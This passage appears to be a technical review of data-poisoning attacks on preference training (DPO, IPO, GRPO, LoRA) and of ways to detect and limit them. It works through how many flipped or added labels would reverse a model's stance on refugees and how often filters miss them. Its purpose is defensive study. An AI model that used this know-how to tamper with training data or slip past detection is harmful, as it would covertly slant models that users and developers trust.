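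The extra penalty matters even more. Ordinary DPO doesn't have one, and with λ at zero the limit is never positive. In DPO the penalty discourages changes to the language model's weights, while in reward-based training it discourages large weights in the reward model. If both models use the same features, the reward weights an attacker needs are only β times as large as the change in the language model's weights. With β at 0.1, the penalty on the reward model is a hundred times smaller, which would explain much of DPO's advantage in the theory.

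Their theory also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best possible model for whatever reward model it gets. It therefore ignores the possibility that the language model won't produce the answers the attacker needs, which appears to be where PPO resisted tampering in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. The theory and the experiments are compatible because the theory covers added pairs, exact training and distant targets, while the experiments mostly cover triggered flips in short training runs.

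### Other ways to train directly on pairs

DPO has several relatives that also learn from pairs without a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues compared five of these methods on Llama 2 7B. They flipped pairs from HH-RLHF and added a trigger, aiming to make the model less helpful in one set of runs and less harmless in another. The first three columns give the drop in the model's score when the trigger was present, and the last gives the change in helpfulness when it was absent:

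| Method | Drop in helpfulness | Drop in harmlessness | Average drop | Change in helpfulness without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 8.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 9.0 |

The trigger had the least effect on models trained with identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one grows, whereas IPO penalises the model for exceeding a fixed lead. Fu and colleagues suggest that this helps by reducing overfitting.

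IPO shifts the log-odds of the two answers by (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the share of labels favouring the attacker's answer. In the refugee example, with β at 0.1 and honest labels split 60:40 against the attacker, reversing the model's stance would take 128 flips out of 400 labels under IPO, compared with 62 under DPO. At this β, IPO can't shift the log-odds by more than 5 even if every label agrees, so it would also limit the effect of an honest majority.

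IPO looks worse in the last column, where its helpfulness changed by 21 points without the trigger, more than under any other method. Fu and colleagues report only the size of that change, not its direction. If helpfulness fell, the attack spread to ordinary prompts and the trigger added only 8 points to the drop. An attacker trying to slant a model's answers for everyone would care more about ordinary prompts than triggered ones.

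Robust DPO (rDPO) adjusts the loss on the assumption that some labels are wrong. Fu and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable than the alternatives, but in their results its average drop is slightly smaller than DPO's. SimPO, which does not use a reference model, and SLiC-HF, which stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it is big enough, also came within three points of DPO. Differences that small could easily be due to chance if each figure comes from one training run. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024) tests Rando and Tramèr's attack on DPO, IPO and two other methods, and also questions how robust they are.

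### GRPO and online DPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a newer method related to PPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Sanderson and colleagues argue that tampering with preference data can't affect GRPO, because its rewards come from rules, such as checking whether a sum is correct. They did not test this experimentally.

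Their argument holds for mathematics but not for abortion or immigration, where no rule can check the answer. A developer who wanted to use GRPO on political questions would need a reward model or an AI judge to score the answers. Someone could then tamper with the preference pairs used to train the reward model, as with PPO, or edit the judge's instructions, as Ding and colleagues did.

GRPO could even amplify a small slant in the reward model. It usually divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model writes eight answers about refugees, and a tampered reward model gives seven of them the same score and one restrictive answer a higher score. The restrictive answer's advantage is about 2.6 whether it scored a tenth of a point or ten points higher than the others. Real scores vary for many other reasons,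 which would mask some very small slants, so only an experiment could show how much this matters.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested attacks on GRPO in which several computers shared the work of generating answers and some of them supplied tampered ones. Within 20 training steps, more than 60 percent of the answers written by the honest computers' models carried the attackers' content. The attackers did not change any preference labels, so the result doesn't indicate how many flipped pairs GRPO could withstand.

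Online DPO has the current model write both answers in each pair and a judge label them, then applies the DPO loss. Like PPO, it can only reinforce what the model already writes. An attacker could not insert a finished answer through the dataset, but a biased judge would influence every new pair. Online DPO would therefore probably resist attempts to plant unfamiliar behaviour, as PPO does, but offer less protection against a change in political stance.

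### How LoRA could help or hinder tampering

LoRA limits each layer's change to a few directions. In practice it also scales the added matrices, so that the layer computes with

W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where α is a fixed number and r is the rank. Pathmanathan and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which doubles BA.

A low rank may be enough to tamper with a simple behaviour, because LoRA's rank limit restricts how many different things an update can do, not how far it can go in one direction. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for ordinary tasks, and Agiza and colleagues used LoRA to move models in both political directions.

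The size of a LoRA update depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the scaling factor α. A small update keeps the model near the reference model, much as a high β does, and weakens the effect of honest and tampered labels alike. LoRA doesn't necessarily change the model less than full fine-tuning does, because developers usually give it a higher learning rate.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared the two directly. Their theory looks at how far training on one example changes the model's response to another. For a layer that receives inputs h and h′ from the two examples, part of that influence is

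full fine-tuning: h · h′

LoRA: (Ah) · (Ah′)

The matrix A reduces each input to r numbers, so LoRA can't distinguish two inputs that differ only in what A discards. A backdoor requires the model to treat a prompt with the trigger differently from the same prompt without it, which should be harder under LoRA. But a wrong label should do more harm, because the model is less able to fit it as an isolated exception. The theory assumes that A stays fixed at its random starting values and that the network is infinitely wide, so it predicts the direction of these effects but not their size.

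Their main experiments matched both predictions. They trained BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on six tasks, each with two possible labels, and repeated each run five times. When they flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the share of flipped labels. When they planted a backdoor trigger, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30 percent on some tasks. Raising LoRA's rank made the model more resistant to random flips but less resistant to backdoors.

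The learning rate complicates these results. Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, but a rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA. They had tuned these settings to make each method perform well, which is a sensible way to compare methods as people use them. But rank and learning rate changed together, and a higher learning rate could itself make a model fit wrong labels more closely.

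They also tested a generative model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, using supervised fine-tuning with 2 percent of the examples tampered with. Three kinds of trigger attack tried to make it answer harmful requests:

| Attack | Success with full fine-tuning | Success with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

LoRA did better in each comparison, but an attack that works 85 percent of the time is still effective. All six figures are consistent with a test of 99 prompts. If 99 prompts were used, the differences are six, four and two answers, and each could be due to chance.

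Neither of these attacks closely resembles an attempt to change a model's stance on immigration. Random flips have no consistent direction and mainly make a classifier less accurate, while a political attacker flips labels from one political side to the other. The honest and tampered pairs push the model toward opposite answers to the same question, and LoRA's low rank doesn't obviously favor either. LoRA might have more influence on whether the shift spreads to taxes or crime, since the weight updates for all topics have to share the same few directions.

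The studies of tampering with DPO can't settle the matter because many of them used only LoRA, including those by Pathmanathan and colleagues and Agiza and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues used full fine-tuning for DPO, and their attack succeeded when they tampered with a random 2 percent of the pairs, compared with the 4 to 5 percent that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed with LoRA. That difference fits Liang and colleagues' finding that LoRA resists backdoors, but the two DPO studies also used different models, learning rates and measures of success. A fair test would train the same model on the same tampered pairs with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, after adjusting the learning rates so that all the versions learn equally well from clean data.

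## Can tampered pairs be found before training?

Developers can find labels that someone changed after collection if they kept a trustworthy record of the originals. A label that an annotator gave dishonestly is much harder to find, because on a contested issue it looks like a sincere opinion. Statistical tests can detect a large one-sided shift on one issue, but the published error rates for these tests come from experiments on other topics.

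### Where each pair came from

The provenance of a piece of data is where it came from and who has changed it since. For a preference pair, that means who or what labelled it, when, under which instructions, and which model wrote the answers. With this information, a developer who suspects one annotator, vendor or version of an AI judge's rubric can pull out all the labels from that source.

A developer can catch later changes by computing a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anything in the record does, and digitally signing the list of hashes. Comparing the data with the list just before training exposes every flip made since the signing, as well as any added pair, because its hash isn't in the list. False alarms almost never occur. The malicious training tool that Entezami and Naseh proposed leaves the original file intact, so the comparison has to cover the data the tool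 actually feeds to the model.

The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and its partners recommend much of this in *AI Data Security* (2025), which lists digital signatures, provenance tracking and secure storage among its best practices and treats maliciously modified data as one of three main risks. ADMIN Magazine's summary, *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, includes checking that sources are reliable and signing each trusted revision of a dataset.

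Later guidance covers data bought or downloaded from others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that third-party datasets may already be compromised. New Zealand's NCSC, which issued the same guidance as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, advises organisations to consider these risks when deciding what to ask vendors. In March 2026, the NSA released supply-chain guidance that names data poisoning as a risk, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

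A valid signature shows that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the label was given honestly. Signatures therefore help catch altered downloads and changes made by training tools or by staff who edit finished data. They don't help against annotators, users who rate answers, the author of a judge's rubric, or a publisher who tampers with the data before signing it.

### What annotators' histories can show

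If each label carries an annotator's ID, a developer can look for people whose choices are unusual on one topic. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly individual annotators in an open dataset called Community Alignment favoured particular features of answers. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most annotators disliked it, but an estimated 18 percent preferred it. Some preferences also varied with annotators' country, gender or politics. The study aimed to personalise models, but the same method could estimate how strongly each annotator favours restrictive answers on immigration, provided each person has labelled many pairs on that topic.

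In the refugee example, 400 of the 40,000 pairs compare answer A (admit more) with answer B (admit fewer), and 62 flips overturn an honest 60:40 majority for A. If 40 annotators label ten pairs each and would each honestly choose A six times, each can flip at most six pairs, so the attack needs at least 11 annotators. If four specialists instead label 100 pairs each, two are enough.

An annotator who chooses B ten times out of ten may still be honest. If every choice were an independent draw with a 40 percent chance of B, only about one annotator in 10,000 would choose B all ten times. But people have settled views, and someone who sincerely wants fewer refugees admitted might choose B every time.

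Showing annotators the same pair twice mainly catches carelessness, because someone with a firm political aim can choose consistently. A sudden change from an annotator's own earlier choices is more informative. New instructions, different prompts or an event in the news could also cause such a change, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

### Checking pairs one at a time

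Ordinary labeling errors easily outnumber the flipped labels in a small attack. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo review 2,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and it judged 18 of the labels (0.9 percent) wrong. At that rate, a dataset of 40,000 pairs would contain about 360 wrong labels before any tampering.

Some filters look for answers that differ from clean text, so they find little evidence of tampering when an attacker only swaps which answer is labeled as preferred. Injected answers can also look ordinary, as Baumgärtner and colleagues found with the ones they used. Other filters use a reward model trained on trusted data and flag pairs whose labels contradict the model's preferences.

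*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) measured both kinds of filter on tampered preference pairs for image generators, setting each threshold so that it flagged 5 percent of clean pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results also show how often their clean reward model disagreed with honest pairs and with their main type of injected pair, which ranked the attacker's answer above an ordinary rejected one:

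| Check | Source | Tampered pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean images (Mahalanobis) | *The Alignment Illusion* | 23.8% | 5% |
| Outlier search (Isolation Forest) | *The Alignment Illusion* | 2.6% | 5% |
| Low reward for the preferred image | *The Alignment Illusion* | 8.6% | 5% |
| Low reward gap between the two images | *The Alignment Illusion* | 4.5% | 5% |
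| Clean reward model disagrees, HH-RLHF | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 42% | 28% |
| Clean reward model disagrees, SHP | Baumgärtner and colleagues | 20% | 27% |

Two of the first four filters did worse than flagging pairs at random. If the best of them worked equally well on the refugee example, it would find about 15 of the 62 flips and also flag about 2,000 honest pairs. On SHP, the clean reward model scored the rejected answer higher more often in honest pairs than in the main type of tampered pair. It did better on the attack's other pairs, which involved answers with the opposite tone. Across both types, it would flag roughly 48 percent of tampered pairs on HH-RLHF and 39 percent on SHP, but it would also flag more than a quarter of the honest pairs.

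For the refugee pairs, a reward model trained on honest labels would score A above B. Its scores would conflict with all 222 labels that favour B after the attack. Of these labels, 62 were flipped and 160 are honest.

Influence estimates have the same weakness. They approximate how much the trained model's answers would change if training left out a given pair. Computing them requires a trained model and a set of test questions. They could show which pairs affect answers about refugees, but in the two-answer example, an honest label for B and a flipped one have the same influence.

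### Reading features inside a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, ranked pairs by what a reward model responds to in them. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. People can often interpret these features. GPT-4o helped the researchers pick 32 of the 16,384 features as clearly related to safety. Each pair then received the score

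s = Φ(y⁺)/|y⁺| − Φ(y⁻)/|y⁻|

Here Φ is the total activity of the "safe" features in an answer minus that of the "unsafe" ones, |y| is the length of the text in tokens, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. A high score means the label strongly rewards safe behaviour.

The researchers tested the score by flipping the highest-scoring pairs and retraining. These are the one-billion-parameter model's results on RewardBench, a test of reward models:

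| Training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% flipped, largest reward gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% flipped, highest SAFER scores | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping 0.5 percent of the pairs, about 510 chosen by SAFER score, lowered the safety score to 83.1. Chat scores held up, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the drop in safety.

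Flipping a pair reverses the sign of its score, so these flipped pairs should fall at the bottom of the ranking if the developer scores them with a trusted reward model. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs, but only from the original data, so they did not measure how much tampering this would detect. Removing 4 percent worked best, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing 4 percent at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more of the lowest-scoring pairs brought no further improvement, which the researchers attribute to losing rare but informative cases. The gains are small, and the paper gives two different safety scores, 95.95 and 94.83, for the larger model after removing 8 percent.

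A version for immigration would need features that distinguish arguments for admitting more people from arguments for admitting fewer. It could then rank pairs by political direction, but the lowest-ranked pairs would again include both flipped pairs and honest minority views.

### Counting labels on each issue

Counting how the labels split on an issue can reveal an attack even when no single pair looks suspicious. Statistics for the whole dataset are too coarse to reveal it. If a trusted reward model agrees with 72 percent of the 40,000 labels, the number of agreements would vary by about 90 through chance alone, and the 62 flipped labels would lower it by at most 62.

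Among the 400 refugee pairs, the same flips raise the share favouring B from 40 to 55.5 percent. The standard test divides that shift by the variation expected from chance:

z = (0.555 − 0.40) / √(0.40 × 0.60 / 400) ≈ 6.3

A shift of 6.3 standard deviations would occur by chance less than once in a billion datasets. If an attacker instead adds 139 pairs, B reaches the same share of the new total of 539, which is a shift of 7.3 standard deviations. The topic also grows by a third.

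The test assumes that the developer knows the honest split, can find every refugee pair, and is counting independent labels. The evidence looks much weaker without those assumptions:

| Situation | Size of the shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Honest split known, all labels independent | 6.3 |
| Developer finds only half the refugee pairs | 4.5 |
| Honest split estimated from 100 trusted pairs | 2.8 |
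| Honest split varies between batches by a standard deviation of 5 points | 2.8 |
| 40 annotators give ten labels each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each person's labels | 2.7 |
| Refugee pairs hidden among 4,000 immigration pairs with the same honest split | 2.0 |

Variation between batches could come from new annotators or a change in public opinion rather than tampering. Labels from the same annotator are also correlated, so ten labels from one person with firm views carry much less information than ten labels from ten people.

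A developer also has to test many topics, because the attacker's target is unknown. With 1,000 topics and a threshold of two standard deviations, about 46 would raise an alarm by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5 percent requires a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations, which only the top two rows of the table exceed.

Smaller attacks are harder to detect, even when the honest split is known exactly. When honest labels favour B by 60:40, the 19 flips that restore A move the split by only 1.9 standard deviations.

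### Summaries of what a dataset rewards

A developer who doesn't know which issues to count can generate a readable summary of the whole dataset. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) proposed turning preference data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva and colleagues' newer method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

One method converts both answers in each pair to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between them. This gives 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a second model checks the description against other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length. The features predicted labels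 with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some of the findings are political. In PRISM, giving substantive information about abortion raised an answer's chance of winning by 11 points, while asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered it by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Without that check, the result could be mistaken for a right-leaning slant or even an attack, although 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn from these labels to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

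The method needs no trusted baseline, but the researchers didn't test it on tampered data. It may also miss a small topic, because the refugee pairs are only 1 percent of the example dataset, while the rarest feature in the paper's main list of examples occurs in 4 percent of its dataset.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, such as labels that favour one sort of answer whenever the subject is refugees. They predicted how DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset, would change Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model to check. Predictions based on the topics of the answers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the observed changes, and predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58 percent. The method also showed that Dolci rewarded complying with some unsafe requests, and the model did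 become less safe after training.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the predictions for particular prompts did worse because many groups made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. That share of the example dataset would be 40 pairs, a tenth of the refugee pairs. The 62 flips are only 0.155 percent of the data, so they may move a real model less than the two-answer formula predicts.

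Another approach is to look for a written instruction that would have much the same effect as training on the dataset. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and replace its system prompt with a block of numbers, which they optimise to fit the preference labels. They then ask the model to put that block into words, and keep the sentences that fit the labels best.

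The researchers tested this on 25,000 real pairs, selected from 740,000 because their labels agreed slightly with a hidden instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. Nobody had changed a label, so every record could have carried a valid signature. On almost every model tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually identify the trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs scored near zero. However, the researchers had selected every pair for the trait, and they warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's strongest effects. A few dozen flipped labels among 40,000 pairs would probably not produce one of those effects.

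### Tests against covert changes of sentiment

The most extensive test of data filters comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target or praised it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. They measured how often those models named the target when asked for a favourite, but did not test the models' stance on policies.

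The researchers tried 11 defences, including one that only removed a random tenth of the data. A word-frequency filter and an AI judge each caught every sample in a conventional trigger attack. On the covert data, no version of either filter flagged more than 6 percent of samples. The basic versions flagged similar shares of clean data, 3.6 and 7.8 percent. Giving the judge the attack's target and method hardly helped. The judge failed partly because the researchers had already used the same model to remove samples with detectable sentiment.

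The other defences mostly failed too. These are the rates at which GPT-4.1 named the target after fine-tuning on the filtered data:

| Target | Random removal | Fully informed AI judge | Paraphrasing every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues understate the effect of paraphrasing when they call the reductions marginal. Paraphrasing cut the rate for Stalin by three quarters and GPT-4.1 Mini's rate for Reagan from 78 to 24 percent. Even a classifier trained on known samples of all four attacks stopped only the one for Stalin.

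Nobody has shown that preference pairs can carry a political stance without containing visible opinions. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* comes closest, since its pairs contained only number sequences. But Draganov and colleagues' main datasets consisted entirely of tampered samples, and when they diluted these datasets, success depended on the share of tampered samples, not their number. An attacker who needs a large share has to control a whole source of data, which provenance checks are better suited to catching than content filters.

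### When the filter changes the model's position

A filter that removes unusual opinions can shift a model's stance even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose the 400 refugee labels are all honest and split evenly between the two answers. Under the two-answer formula, the model then chooses B 10 percent of the time. If a filter mistakenly removes 40 of the 200 labels for B, the model chooses B about 1 percent of the time. An attacker would have to flip 22 of the labels for B to cause the same drop.

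Which views a filter removes depends on who did the labelling. If most annotators favour admitting more refugees, a filter that flags disagreement with the majority will mostly remove restrictive views, and the reverse if most favour admitting fewer. In the 60:40 example, deleting every label that the trusted reward model contradicts would remove all 62 flips, but also every honest vote for B.

Correcting labels can have an even larger effect. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote for answers that complied with harmful requests. Reversing up to 1,000 of those votes raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9 to 46.2 percent without harming its other scores. This is the same operation as a flip attack, but the researchers could justify it because the safety questions had agreed answers, which a question about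 refugee numbers does not.

When an alarm flags pairs on a political issue, a safer response is to keep them out of training until new annotators from several political camps have relabelled the topic. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, three new labels for each of the 400 refugee pairs would cost at least $1,200. If the labels are independent, even one new label per pair would give the developer a baseline against which the 62 flips amount to 4.5 standard deviations.

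## What limits the damage when tampered pairs get through?

Developers can limit the effect of tampered pairs without knowing which ones they are. They can change the training loss, cap how much any one source contributes, or test the trained model and retrain it if its stance has shifted. The best-known loss designed to tolerate wrong labels assumes that the errors are random, and it can strengthen a one-sided attack on a single issue. Capping sources and comparing the model's stance before and after training look more promising against political tampering, though nobody appears to have tested either for this purpose.

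### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed robust DPO (rDPO) for datasets in which every label has the same chance, ε, of being wrong. Their loss for one pair is

[ (1 − ε) · L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · L(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε)

L(y⁺, y⁻) is the ordinary DPO loss on the label as recorded, and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the label reversed. Suppose 100 labels should all favour the same answer, but random errors reverse ten of them. With ε at 0.1, rDPO in effect counts (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.8 = 100 labels for that answer and none for the other. The loss therefore equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels. The developer has to know ε or find a good value by trial. Training also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 25 times as many if 40 percent of the labels are wrong.

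The rDPO correction works well on random errors. Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40 percent of 10,000 labels at random and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The reviews scored 0.88 out of 1 with DPO and 0.99 with rDPO. DPO also scored 0.99 when the labels were clean.

Flips concentrated on one issue can reverse its majority, while random errors would be expected only to narrow it. In the refugee example, 240 of 400 honest labels favour answer A (admit more) and 160 favour answer B (admit fewer). Random errors at a rate of 15.5 percent would leave about 228 for A and 172 for B, and rDPO would restore the original split. An attacker who flips 62 labels from A to B also changes 15.5 percent of them, but leaves 178 for A and 222 for B. rDPO then treats B's majority as honest and widens it.

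The table compares DPO, rDPO and an older loss called conservative DPO, which adds the reversed-label term where rDPO subtracts it. It uses the two-answer formula with β at 0.1 and ε at 15.5 percent:

| Loss | Effective labels, A:B | Trained model gives B | Flips needed to reverse the stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 178:222 | 50% | 62 |
| rDPO | 168:232 | 73% | 56 |
| Conservative DPO | 185:215 | 34% | 72 |

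Conservative DPO does better here because it weakens every majority, whether or not tampering produced it. It did worse than plain DPO on the film reviews. If the developer instead sets ε to the tampering rate for the whole dataset, 0.155 percent, rDPO changes the refugee count by less than one label.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does on any mislabeled pair. They rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, which may be true of the whole dataset but false on the one issue an attacker chose. In PoisonBench, where labels were flipped deliberately, Fu and colleagues found rDPO only slightly more resistant than DPO, while IPO was somewhat more resistant.

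### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai designed a defence against deliberate label flips. As in their work on attacks, they assume a log-linear model, where flipping a pair shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, equal to β times the distance between the two answers' features. A developer can calculate the size of this shift before training, and it is the same whichever answer the label favours.

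One method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts. Another, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but reduces their weight, giving the least weight to the pair that could do the most harm. K must be at least the number of flips the attacker made.

For any set of up to K flips, they prove that Trim-K keeps the gradient within this distance of the gradient on clean data:

clean-data bias + K · δ / (N − K)

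N is the number of pairs, and δ is the largest possible shift among the pairs that remain. The clean-data bias is the error from discarding good pairs, which is at most 4βK/N. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the data determines the model's weights, gives a limit on how far those weights can end up from those of a model trained on clean data. This also limits the KL divergence between the two models' answers to any prompt.

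The guarantee can be too loose to protect a small issue. If the refugee answers have exactly opposite features and no other pairs affect them, the limit on the KL divergence is at least 43 when K is 62. Moving the model from giving answer B 0.2 percent of the time to 50 percent takes a divergence of only about 0.7.

Trimming wouldn't restore the stance in that example either. All 400 refugee pairs have the same possible shift, so removing 62 of them regardless of label would leave B's majority roughly as large as before. Removing all 400 would defeat the attack but also discard every honest opinion on the issue. The model would then go back to giving B 10 percent of the time.

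The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from SHP and a simple model that scored fixed numerical summaries of the answers. The researchers flipped 30 percent of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest possible shifts, and on pairs chosen to push the model towards a particular target. They then measured the average KL divergence from a clean-trained model, so lower is better:

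| Method | Random flips | Largest possible shifts | Chosen for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a weight penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a weight penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

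rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against flips chosen for a target, even though the researchers gave it the true error rate. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs that the model finds hard to fit. Under a one-sided attack, those can be the honest pairs.

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. In the targeted attack, only 42 percent of the flipped pairs were ones it removes, and it did worse than plain DPO. Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the weight penalty, which keeps the model's weights near those of the reference model. Adding trimming to the penalty reduced the divergence by a further 9 percent. WDPO, which was designed for data whose sources change over time, did slightly better than the penalty and trimming combined.

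These defences also move the model when nobody has tampered with the data. On clean labels, the weight penalty alone produced a divergence of 0.069, and WDPO produced 0.096. When the developer wrongly allowed for 48,000 flips, Trim-K produced 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. In smaller tests on three datasets, using a different KL measure, a targeted attack on 5 percent of the labels moved plain DPO by 0.010 to 0.015. The methods with a weight penalty ended up 0.023 to 0.039 away, so they did more harm than the attack. They did better than plain DPO on all three datasets only once the attacker had flipped 20 percent of the labels.

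All these figures are averages over many prompts, so a change on one political issue could go unnoticed. The proofs don't cover neural networks, though a very small one gave similar results.

### Limiting what one source can contribute

A developer can use separate data sources for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model, so that someone who tampers with one doesn't control the other. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested this by having a clean reward model choose among answers from their tampered language models. In the early rounds, it seldom chose answers that mentioned the attacker's target in the tone the attacker wanted, and it chose them often only once they made up most of the language model's output. The researchers didn't retrain the language models on the clean reward model's choices. Doing so might have shown a larger benefit, because the language models had already learned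 from several rounds of tampered selection.

Separation should help most with PPO, because Sanderson and colleagues' attack on PPO needed tampering at both stages. It does much less for DPO, which they corrupted through the preference pairs alone.

Caps limit how many pairs any one annotator, vendor or dataset can supply. Nobody appears to have measured their effect on a model's stance, but the refugee example shows why the cap has to apply to each issue separately. An attacker needs to add 139 pairs to reverse the stance. A cap of 5 percent of the whole dataset allows about 2,000 pairs from one source, so it wouldn't stop the attack. A cap of 5 percent of the refugee pairs allows only 21, which would raise the share of B answers from 0.2 to about 0.7 percent. To reverse the stance, the attacker would then need six sources that appear independent.

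Caps on each annotator's contribution limit honest enthusiasts and attackers alike, so no one has to judge which opinions are sincere. They fail if one person can open many accounts, or if several vendors use the same annotators. They also don't help when an AI judge labels every pair, unless the developer divides the work among judges with separately written instructions.

### A higher β and fewer passes

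Raising β makes tampering harder, as Pathmanathan and colleagues found, but it also weakens the effect of honest labels. If honest annotators in the refugee example had favoured B by 60 to 40, the model would give B 14 percent of the time with β at 1 and 86 percent of the time with β at 0.1. A high β therefore preserves whatever stance the model already had, including one planted during supervised fine-tuning.

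*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that a smaller β makes DPO more stable when pairs contain poor-quality answers. This seems to conflict with the advice to use a larger β, but reversed labels are a different problem, and the same paper finds DPO weak against them however well it handles poor answers.

Training for fewer passes through the data helped only against small attacks. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' trigger experiments, stopping after two passes instead of five would have prevented most of the harm from tampering with a selected 0.5 percent of pairs, but almost none of the harm from tampering with a selected 4 percent.

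### Comparing models before and after

An audit after training should compare the new model with its predecessor, and if possible with a model trained on clean data, by asking each the same questions about a fixed set of issues. The predecessor is easier to obtain, but it usually differs from the new model in many ways besides the preference data. Comparing against a model trained on clean data isolates the effect of tampering, but the developer needs data it can trust to train one.

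Ordinary quality tests can't be relied on to reveal tampering. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models scored 71.8 percent on honest HH-RLHF pairs and about 73 percent on SHP, both before and after tampering.

If a model's position on immigration shifts a lot while its positions on taxes, crime and abortion stay the same, that is a reason to inspect the immigration data. Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a model on 20 issues, using a 10-point scale, and models trained on the same clean data typically differ from their average by 0.3 points on each issue. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5 percent, the auditor would have to ignore shifts smaller than about 1.3 points. Training three copies of each version and averaging their scores would lower that threshold to about 0.7 points, but the auditor would still miss attacks that caused smaller shifts.

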